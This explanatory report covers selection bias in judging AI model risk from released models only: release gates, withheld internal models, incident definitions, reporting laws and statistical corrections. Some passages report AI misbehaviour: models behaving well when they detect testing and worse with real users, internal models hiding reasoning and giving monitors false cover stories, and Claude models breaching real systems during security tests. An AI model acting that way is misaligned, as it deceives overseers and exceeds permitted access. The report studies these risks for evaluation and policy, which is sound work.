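# Estimating the risk of unreleased and future AI models from the record of released ones

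## Why field data on released models is a filtered sample

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before deciding whether to release it. They release some models to everyone and some only to chosen customers, and they never release others. Field data, which come from incident reports, usage logs and outside research, therefore cover only models that a developer judged safe enough to release. A regulator may want to know how dangerous the unreleased models are, what would happen if a less strict company released more of them, or what to expect of a model that nobody has built yet. Field data are relevant to all of these questions, but developers chose which models to release with risk in mind. Treating released models as a random sample of all models is therefore an error, known in statistics as selection bias.

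### The gate and what can happen to a candidate

A release gate is the set of tests and judgements a developer uses to decide whether to release a model. A candidate is any finished model version assessed at the gate, whether or not it is released.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish an outline of the conditions a model must meet before release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice.

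Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists similar factors: capability and alignment tests by its own staff and, where appropriate, by outsiders, the safeguards in place, and a judgement on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose comparable dangers, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Two equally risky models can therefore receive different decisions because one is more useful, or because a competitor has already released something like it.

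OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of test questions, monitoring of a model during training and internal use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of several developers. Elements shared by these policies include a timetable for testing and an intention to draw out a model's full abilities, so that the results do not understate what it can do.

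A release decision can have several outcomes, and two of them can apply to the same model. Anthropic, for example, offered one new model in two configurations. It released Claude Fable 5 generally, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It provided Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners.

A candidate can also fail and be released later, after retraining or with better protections, so the version the public gets differs somewhat from the one the developer first tested. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company had called the Mythos technology too dangerous for the general public, then announced that stronger safeguards would let it sell models of that level to all customers. Similarly, in August 2026, OpenAI's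 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did reach it and needed stronger safeguards before release.

The other unreleased models are kept for internal use or abandoned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections, so a model can be suitable for the company's own engineers but not for its customers. Many safety policies include conditions for halting development, but abandoned models leave the least public evidence because a company that halts a project has little reason to publish what it found.

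A candidate model that the public cannot use counts as held back, even if the company's staff use it every day. Restricted releases such as Mythos 5 also count as held back, although their few, carefully chosen users produce some field data.

The criteria for releasing a model also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. "Released" therefore means something different for a model from 2024 than for one from late 2026, and a data set that pools the two mixes models that passed through different filters.

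### Model 2, and the models that staff do not want to release

This filtering matters because at least one held-back model was better than anything its maker sold, as became clear in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* covered a risk report in which Anthropic described an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

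The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the test. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's summary that Model 2 was better in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, contrasts two results. On a general capability index, Model 2 led by 1.5 points, which he puts at about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

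Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. It would therefore be wrong to count Model 2 as a model that was considered for release and rejected. Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons for keeping it internal: the model may be too specialised for internal tasks to make a good product, or too dangerous, or the company may worry that releasing it would speed up its rivals. An outsider cannot tell which of these applies. A model kept internal because it is dangerous gives more reason to worry about held-back models in general than one kept internal because it would make a poor chatbot.

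Three months later, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) gave the danger explanation some support, though not for Model 2 specifically. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some people in and around the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

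The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many models are involved or give any test results for them, so the article provides no figures to use in a calculation. Still, it makes it hard to assume that the withheld models resemble the released ones. If the companies took the course under debate, field data would keep accumulating for older and weaker models but not for the strongest ones.

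### What the field shows, in symbols

For each candidate model, *X* is everything on record about it before the release decision: its size, safeguards and test results. The decision, *S*, is 1 if the developer released the model to the public and 0 if it held the model back. The outcome, *Y*, is 1 if the model causes a serious incident within six months of release and 0 if it does not.

For a held-back model, *Y* means what would have happened if the developer had released it. It does not include the harm a model can do while still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists several such harms, including theft of the model, misuse by employees and sabotage by the model itself, and Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These harms occur with different users and under different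 safeguards, so they do not show what the same model would have done if released.

Write P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) for the probability of an incident among released models; the upright bar reads "given that". Field data estimate this quantity and no other. They do not give P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0), the probability among held-back models, and so they do not give P(*Y* = 1), the probability among all candidates, because the overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups:

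P(*Y* = 1) = P(*S* = 1) × P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) + P(*S* = 0) × P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0)

Criminal courts have the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a paper on comparing algorithms with human decision-makers, starts from the fact that released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

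An analyst's options for dealing with the held-back models depend on what was recorded about them. Truncated data contains no record of these models. The analyst may not know how many there were, so every term on the right-hand side of the equation is unknown except P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1). Censored data includes the held-back models' features and test results, and only their outcomes are missing. The analyst then knows P(*S* = 1) and P(*S* = 0) and can check, for instance, whether the held-back models did much worse on the tests or only slightly worse.

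A developer that keeps a release log, meaning a record of every candidate, its results, the decision and the reasons, has censored data. The public mostly has truncated data. Under its policy, Anthropic reports on all its public models, but must report on an internal model only if it has determined that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, significantly beyond those of models in earlier reports. It may report on others voluntarily. Model 2 is therefore in the public record, while most of the exploratory versions around it probably are not. The held-back models that outsiders hear about are also a filtered sample, weighted towards the most worrying ones. An outsider who took Model 2 as typical of Anthropic's internal models would overestimate their risk, whereas the usual mistake is to underestimate it by generalising from released models.

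### Forty candidates

A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose developers put 40 candidate models through their release checks, then released 30 and held back 10. Within six months, 3 of the 30 released models caused a serious incident, a rate of 10%.

Now suppose, as nobody in the example could know, that 5 of the 10 held-back models would also have caused one.

| Group | Candidates | Serious incident within six months | Rate |
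|---|---|---|---|
| Released (*S* = 1) | 30 | 3 (observed) | 10% |
| Held back (*S* = 0) | 10 | 5 (supposed, never observed) | 50% |
| All candidates | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The equation gives the same answer: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. The released models' 10% therefore understates the risk of AI models in general by a factor of two and the risk of the held-back models by a factor of five.

Collecting more data on released models reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to filtering. With 3 incidents among 30 released models, the usual 95% confidence interval, which is the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from about 2% to 27%. With ten times as much data, or 30 incidents among 300 released models, the interval narrows to about 7% to 14%. But the rate among all 400 candidates is still 20%, which the wider interval included by luck and the narrower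 one excludes.

The reason is visible if one subtracts the released rate from the overall rate:

P(*Y* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) = P(*S* = 0) × [P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0) − P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1)]

In the example, the gap is 0.25 × (50% − 10%), or 10 percentage points. It depends only on the share of candidates that developers held back and how much riskier those were than the released ones. It does not depend on the number of released models, and watching those models for longer or improving incident reporting would not shrink it.

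### Which way the error runs

Field data usually make the whole set of candidates look safer than it is. A gate is meant to stop risky models, and if it works even moderately well, the held-back group is riskier than the released group and the bracket in the last equation is positive. If the share of models held back stays the same, a better gate makes the error larger. In the forty-candidate example, field data underestimate the overall risk if 2 or more of the 10 held-back models would have caused an incident. If only 1 would have, the two groups have the same rate and there is no error. If none would have, the true rate for all candidates is 7.5%, which is lower than the rate among released models.

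Screening can leave the released models riskier than the ones held back. Suppose some models behave well because they detect that they are being tested, and behave worse once they have real users. These models pass, while the developer holds back models that misbehave openly in testing, including some whose faults would have done little damage in use. If the concealed faults are the more harmful ones, the released group ends up riskier. A little concealment only lets some bad models through and narrows the difference between the groups. The released group is riskier only if, across all candidates, models that pass the tests tend to be riskier than those that fail.

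No public evidence shows that any developer's gate has reached that point, but the possibility shouldn't be dismissed. Mills' sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give human monitors a false "cover story". Axios quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability. Tests that can no longer distinguish between strong models are a weak filter even when no model is hiding anything.

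The direction of the bias can also differ from one kind of harm to another. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that came before Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released to date. Yet the company considered it too dangerous for the general public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Leaving Mythos Preview out of the field data probably makes the candidates look safer than they are if *Y* counts cyberattacks by malicious users, but may make them look worse if *Y* counts harm that a model does against its users' wishes.

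## Defining the risk and building the record

Before estimating anything, an analyst who wants to correct for the gate has to choose which risk to estimate, what counts as an incident, and what to divide the number of incidents by. Two analysts who choose differently can get different answers from the same events without either making a mistake.

### Four risks with different answers

A regulator who asks how dangerous held-back models are may want to know what would have happened if developers had released them all. The relevant probability is P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0), which is 5 in 10 in the forty-candidate example.

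A developer considering a slightly looser gate needs to know the risk from models that narrowly failed, because those are the only ones it would newly admit. Suppose 4 of the 10 held-back models just missed the pass mark, and 1 of those 4 would have caused a serious incident. The risk for the newly admitted models is 25%, and the rate among released models would rise from 3 in 30 to 4 in 34, or about 12%. A developer that applied the 50% figure to the four near misses would expect two extra incidents instead of one.

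Internal models also pose risks when used inside a company, and these can be high even when the risk from release is low. The OECD database entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026. Faults in the test environments caused the breaches, and no customer was involved. The same models might be fairly safe for the public if their released versions blocked hacking tasks. Conversely, a model that strangers can easily persuade to help with harmful tasks may do little harm when only a company's own staff use it. Models that developers later release pose internal risks too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Mythos Preview, which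 was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

The record may contain no models comparable to a future one. Suppose all forty candidates fell short of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity that OpenAI's Astra reached. Whatever their incident rate, an estimate of Astra's risk would then depend on an assumption about how risk grows with hacking ability beyond the range of the data.

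### What counts as an incident

Legal definitions are a natural place to start, but they set very different bars. California's frontier AI law, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
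- A catastrophic risk materialises. This means that a single event of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

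Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has come to harm.

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for model developers sets a lower threshold. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign it must report serious harm to a person's health, violations of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

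The break-ins during Anthropic's tests plausibly meet the European description of a serious breach. They probably don't meet the Californian one, since the OECD's entry mentions no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses and attributes the break-ins to faulty test environments rather than deception. An analyst who adopts California's definition will probably record zero incidents for almost every model. A lower threshold yields more incidents, but they are milder, so the analyst has to assume how the rate of mild harm relates to the rate of severe harm.

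The definition also needs a time limit, such as the six months in the forty-candidate example. A model released last month has not completed its six months, so if it has no recorded incident, the record should mark its outcome as incomplete. The same applies to a model that its developer withdraws early.

### Models, conversations and agent-hours

A gate produces one decision per candidate, so a million conversations with one released model provide a lot of evidence about that model but only one observation about the gate.

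Suppose half of the models that pass a gate misbehave in 1 conversation per 100,000 and the other half in 9 per 100,000, for an average of 5 per 100,000. A million conversations with one model will produce roughly 10 cases of misbehaviour or roughly 90, depending on the model. The analyst learns that model's rate quite accurately, but neither result is close to the 50 expected at the average rate.

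The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, shows the same thing. If an analyst spreads *N* conversations evenly over *M* models, the standard error of the estimated average rate is approximately

√(σ²/*M* + *p*/*N*)

Here *p* is the average rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rate across models, which is 4 per 100,000 in this example. With one model and a million conversations, the standard error is 4.1 per 100,000. Ten million conversations with the same model reduce it only to 4.0, because σ²/*M* does not depend on *N*. If the million conversations were spread across 30 models, the standard error would be 1.0.

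A record of 30 models may provide fewer than 30 independent observations. Successive versions from one developer share training data and methods, so they may share a fault that the developer's tests miss.

Rates per conversation are still useful, because the chance that a model causes an incident depends on how much people use it. If each conversation independently has a probability *r* of causing a serious incident, then over *N* conversations

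P(*Y* = 1) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If *r* is 1 in 100 million, a model that has 10 million conversations in six months has about a 10% chance of causing an incident, and a model that has a billion is almost certain to cause one. A claim about what a held-back model would have done therefore includes a guess about how much people would have used it.

The number of conversations is a poor measure of use for AI agents that work alone for hours, because one request can set off thousands of actions. Agent-hours are a better measure, though an hour spent editing a spreadsheet carries less risk than an hour with access to a company's servers.

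### With or without safeguards

Each row of the record should describe a model together with its safeguards and the people who can use it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a single row for that model would list it as both released and held back.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. They illustrated this with four models that are now long out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have missed this difference,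 and the refusals alone would not have shown how much o1 could help someone who got past its safeguards.

Ordinary field data describe models with their safeguards in place. How a model behaves without safeguards matters if someone steals the weights or finds a way around them. Estimating what would have happened had an unreleased model been released also requires specifying which safeguards it would have had. The developer might have held it back because adequate safeguards did not exist yet.

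### Models that fail and come back

Because developers can repair a failed model and resubmit it, a record that keeps only final versions hides some of the failures.

In the forty-candidate example, each version counts as a separate candidate. Suppose 6 of the 10 held-back versions later passed after retraining, so that their successors are among the 30 released. The 40 candidates then come from 34 distinct models: 24 passed at the first attempt, 6 failed once and then passed, and 4 never passed. Three different pass rates describe these events:

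- 30 of 40 versions passed, or 75%.
- 24 of 34 models passed at the first attempt, or 71%.
- 30 of 34 models passed eventually, or 88%.

A developer that overwrites each failed version with its successor can calculate only the 88% figure, and its record will contain four held-back models instead of ten.

Retraining may remove a fault, or it may only teach the model to pass the test that revealed the fault. Repeated attempts also make a faulty model more likely to pass by chance. If a model with an unchanged fault has a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a resubmitted model than for one that passed the first time.

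A developer can make this visible by giving every version its own identifier and recording its parent's identifier, what changed and why. An analyst can then compare resubmitted and first-time models with the same scores. If the resubmitted ones cause more incidents, retraining is probably hiding faults. With only 6 resubmitted models among 30, though, the comparison would reveal only a very large difference.

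The public record is of limited use for counting model versions. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but each large developer's own safety framework describes how the company decides whether a modification is substantial, so version counts from two companies may not be comparable.

### The release log

These choices determine what a release log needs to contain.

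| Field | What to enter | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version, parent version, changes since the parent | Reveals retraining and repeat attempts |
| Purpose | Whether the developer meant to release the model | Separates failed products from research versions such as Model 2 |
| Configuration | Safeguards, tools, permitted users | Fixes the object that the outcome describes |
| Gate | Version of the policy and tests, pass marks | Allows comparison when the rules change |
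| Test results | Raw scores with and without safeguards, number of attempts, efforts to draw out full ability | A bare pass or fail hides near misses |
| Decision | Outcome, date, who decided, any overruled advice | Shows where people departed from the test results |
| Reasons | Safety, cost, usefulness, rivals' models | Reduces the number of hidden factors |
| Use | Users, conversations and agent-hours, public and internal | Supplies the denominator |
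| Incidents | Dates of occurrence, discovery and report; severity; source of discovery | Supplies the numerator and evidence on missed incidents |

Staff should log every finished model before testing begins. If they log only the models that reach the final decision meeting, projects the company abandoned earlier will be missing, and the data will be truncated rather than censored. Staff should also record the reasons for each decision when it is made, because people who know that a released model later caused an incident may falsely remember having had doubts about it.

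The reasons are probably the hardest field to fill in honestly. "We feared a competitor would copy it" and "we were not sure it was safe" can both be true, but a company may prefer to record only one, particularly if a court could later demand the log.

### What the law puts on record

No law yet requires such a log, but several now require parts of one.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and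 whether it involved internal use. The law does not require the report to include the model's version or its number of users.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Both kinds of document are exempt from public records requests. The public will get only an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders won't be able to use aggregated totals to match incidents to models, let alone to test scores.

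New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 developers do not yet have to report under it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened for large developers.

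The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. These documents are confidential too, and the state's first aggregated report is not due until January 2028. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with company names, addresses, owners and contacts, but does not include a list of models among the required items.

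The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers.

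Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. BCLP notes that signatories must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days and a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days. ALLAI gives a limit of 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

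All of these regimes cover released models best. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a developer to publish test summaries before or when it deploys a model, as California does. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A restricted release such as Mythos 5 should therefore trigger a public report, even though most people cannot use the model, but a candidate that fails and stays on the developer's servers does not. In Europe, the AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

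The rules on internal use fill only part of this gap. Maheshwari and colleagues read all three regimes as requiring reports on the risks of internal use, and propose a common format. They suggest that a report can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model, which is sensible for preventing accidents but gives an analyst one extreme case instead of a list of candidates. Regulators will still not learn how many models failed, what their scores were or why their developers held them back, unless a company volunteers this information or an outside evaluator such as METR gets access.

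New York's AI office can consider additional reporting requirements, which might include a release log, under a clause in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits and give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

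### Incidents that nobody notices or reports

Even for released models, the record is incomplete. Someone has to notice an incident and connect it to a model, then someone has to report it:

observed incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of reporting a detected incident

Suppose Company A's models cause 10 incidents. The company detects 80% of them and reports 75% of those it detects, so the record contains 6. Company B's models cause 20 incidents, but it detects 40% of them and reports 25% of those it detects, so the record contains 2. B looks three times as safe as A in the record, even though B's models caused twice as many incidents. If careful companies tend to have both strict gates and good monitoring, a simple comparison of incident counts could make strict gates look harmful.

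The forty-candidate example assumes that every serious incident is detected and reported. If developers detected 75% of incidents and reported 80% of those, the 3 recorded incidents would correspond to about 5 real ones, and the rate among released models would be 17% instead of 10%.

Some information about incidents will probably be lost both before developers notice them and when they are reported. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the European Commission's concern that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider becomes aware of it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the EU's Code of Practice leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy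 group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic to the law in *Trust but Verify*, but they still say that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

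Changes in the law can also look like changes in risk. If a new legal duty raised the chance that an incident is reported from 40% to 80%, the number of reported incidents would double with no change in the models.

The reports alone give only the product of the three terms, but a second source can help separate them. Suppose developers report 12 incidents, members of the public report 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Developers then reported 6 of the 10 incidents the public reported, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20, of which 4 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. The method requires the two lists to be independent, and AI incident reports often won't be. Spectacular incidents tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the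 estimate too low. California's office could still try the method because it accepts reports from both developers and the public, although the law requires it to review only the developers' reports.

### When the count is zero

Many models will have no recorded incidents, but this does not mean that their risk is zero. If no events occur in *n* independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the probability of an event at about 3/*n*.

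The rule gives the highest probability *p* at which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If all 30 released models in the example had clean records, the upper limit would be 3/30, or about 10% per model (the exact figure is 9.5%). To bring the limit down to 1%, developers would have to release about 300 models without a serious incident.

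Counting conversations gives much smaller numbers, but for a narrower question. A million conversations without an incident put the limit at 3 per million for that model, with those users and safeguards. That limit would still allow for 30 incidents over the next ten million conversations. For the gate, the same data count as only one clean trial. The rule doesn't work for a single trial, because 3/1 is 300%; the exact limit is 95%. For held-back models *n* is zero, so their lack of field incidents sets no limit.

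Under-reporting weakens the rule further. If an incident is recorded with probability *q*, the upper limit becomes about 3/(*nq*). For 30 models with no recorded incidents and *q* at 60%, the limit rises from 10% to about 17%.

### Public incident databases

Outsiders who cannot see official reports often use public databases of AI incidents, most of which draw heavily on the news. These databases are good for learning what kinds of harm occur, and one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. They are much less suitable for calculating rates.

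The numerator needs careful checking. The OECD's database, whose summaries and labels are AI-generated, classes the break-ins during Anthropic's tests as an "incident". This is reasonable because the harm was real, but an analyst studying harm after release should leave them out. The database's entry on Model 2, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, is labelled a "hazard", meaning that the model could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Its summary attributes the decision not to release Model 2 to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, but Anthropic said that it had never meant to release the model. An analyst who relied on the database to fill in the "reasons" column of a release log would therefore list danger as the reason, although the company had given a different explanation.

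After removing duplicates and events outside the definition, an analyst can treat the remaining verified cases as a minimum count of incidents. The true number is higher by an unknown amount that depends partly on what journalists find interesting. Incident databases are also not a fully independent second list for capture–recapture, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor them, along with media reports, for incidents involving their own models.

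A list of incidents lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate. It doesn't count the models that caused no incidents or record how many conversations or agent-hours each model handled. If the number of entries doubles in a year, models may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them twice as much. Telling these explanations apart requires usage figures, which are in developers' logs.

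## Predicting risk from safety-test scores

A release log contains test scores for both released and held-back models. If released models with lower scores tended to have more incidents, an analyst can use that pattern to predict how many incidents the held-back models would have caused. The prediction relies on the assumption that a held-back model is exactly as risky as a released model with the same recorded results, which field data cannot confirm.

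### Same score, same risk

For a test score *x*, the assumption is

P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *S* = 0) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *S* = 1)

Statisticians call outcomes of this kind "missing at random", meaning that once the analyst knows the score, the release decision gives no further information about risk. The name is confusing because the decision itself need not be random.

Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that a lender can assume rejected applicants are as risky as accepted ones with the same scorecard data if it always follows its scorecard. The assumption fails if staff overrule the scorecard because of something it leaves out, such as a court judgment against the applicant. An AI developer's staff can likewise hold back a model over an unrecorded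 worry. Such unrecorded factors probably make held-back models riskier than released ones with the same scores, so predictions based on released models will tend to understate the risk of held-back ones.

Analysts need field outcomes to convert safety-test scores into risks, because a test's failure rate is not in itself the chance of an incident. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail proportions. They calculate that two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk once real-world conditions are taken into account.

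One way to do this is logistic regression, which fits a curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *S* = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bx*)))

The analyst estimates *a* and *b* from the released models, puts each held-back model's score into the formula, and averages the results.

Inverse-probability weighting is an alternative that needs no curve for risk. Let *g*(*x*) be the share of candidates with score *x* that the developer released. If the developer released half the candidates with a certain score, each released one stands in for two candidates. With *n* candidates in total, the estimated incident rate for all of them is

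(1/*n*) × Σ *Yᵢ* / *g*(*xᵢ*), summed over the released models

Suppose the gate in the forty-candidate example had no fixed pass mark, so developers released some models with poor scores and held back some with good ones.

| Score | Candidates | Released | Incidents | Rate among released | Weight 1/*g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 24 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Poor | 16 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |

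The developers held back 4 models with good scores and 6 with poor ones. Regression applies the released models' incident rates to these, giving 4 × 5% + 6 × 20%, or 1.4 expected incidents. Adding the 3 incidents among released models gives (3 + 1.4) / 40, or 11% across all 40 models. Weighting the released models' incidents gives the same rate, (1 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.6) / 40. With finer scores the two methods can disagree, because regression requires a correct model of incidents and weighting requires a correct model of release decisions.

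Adjusting for scores raises the estimate for held-back models from 10% to 14%, but the true figure in this example is 50%. The adjustment removes only a small part of the error if the scores don't reflect most of what makes those models dangerous.

### What a strict pass mark does

Weighting works only if every kind of candidate has some chance of release, so that *g*(*x*) is never zero. This is the overlap condition. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that assuming overlap is rarely reasonable when people decide which cases to observe. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released defendants to compare them with.

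A strict pass mark violates the condition. If the mark is 60 out of 100, no released model has a score below 60, so *g*(*x*) is zero there and the weight 1/*g*(*x*) is undefined. Giving more weight to the models that barely passed doesn't help, because they still have passing scores.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, which studies a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on bail. The system follows fixed rules, so a defendant with a given record could have received only one recommendation. The researchers therefore could not use weighting. They could have fitted a curve to the observed cases and extended it, but many curves fit those cases equally well.

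The same thing happens in the forty-candidate example. Suppose 15 of the released models scored 90 and 1 of them caused an incident, while the other 15 scored 70 and 2 of them did. Of the held-back models, 4 narrowly failed with a score of 55 and 6 clearly failed with 30. The table shows three ways to extrapolate from the released models to scores below the pass mark.

| Score | Logistic curve | Straight line | Constant risk |
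|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (released) | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| 70 (released) | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| 55 (narrow failure) | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| 30 (clear failure) | 42% | 27% | 10% |
| Expected incidents among the 10 held back | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Three incidents among the released models are too few to show that lower scores mean higher risk. The estimated odds of an incident are 2.2 times as high at a score of 70 as at 90, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 27, a range that includes no difference.

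### How far below the mark to trust a prediction

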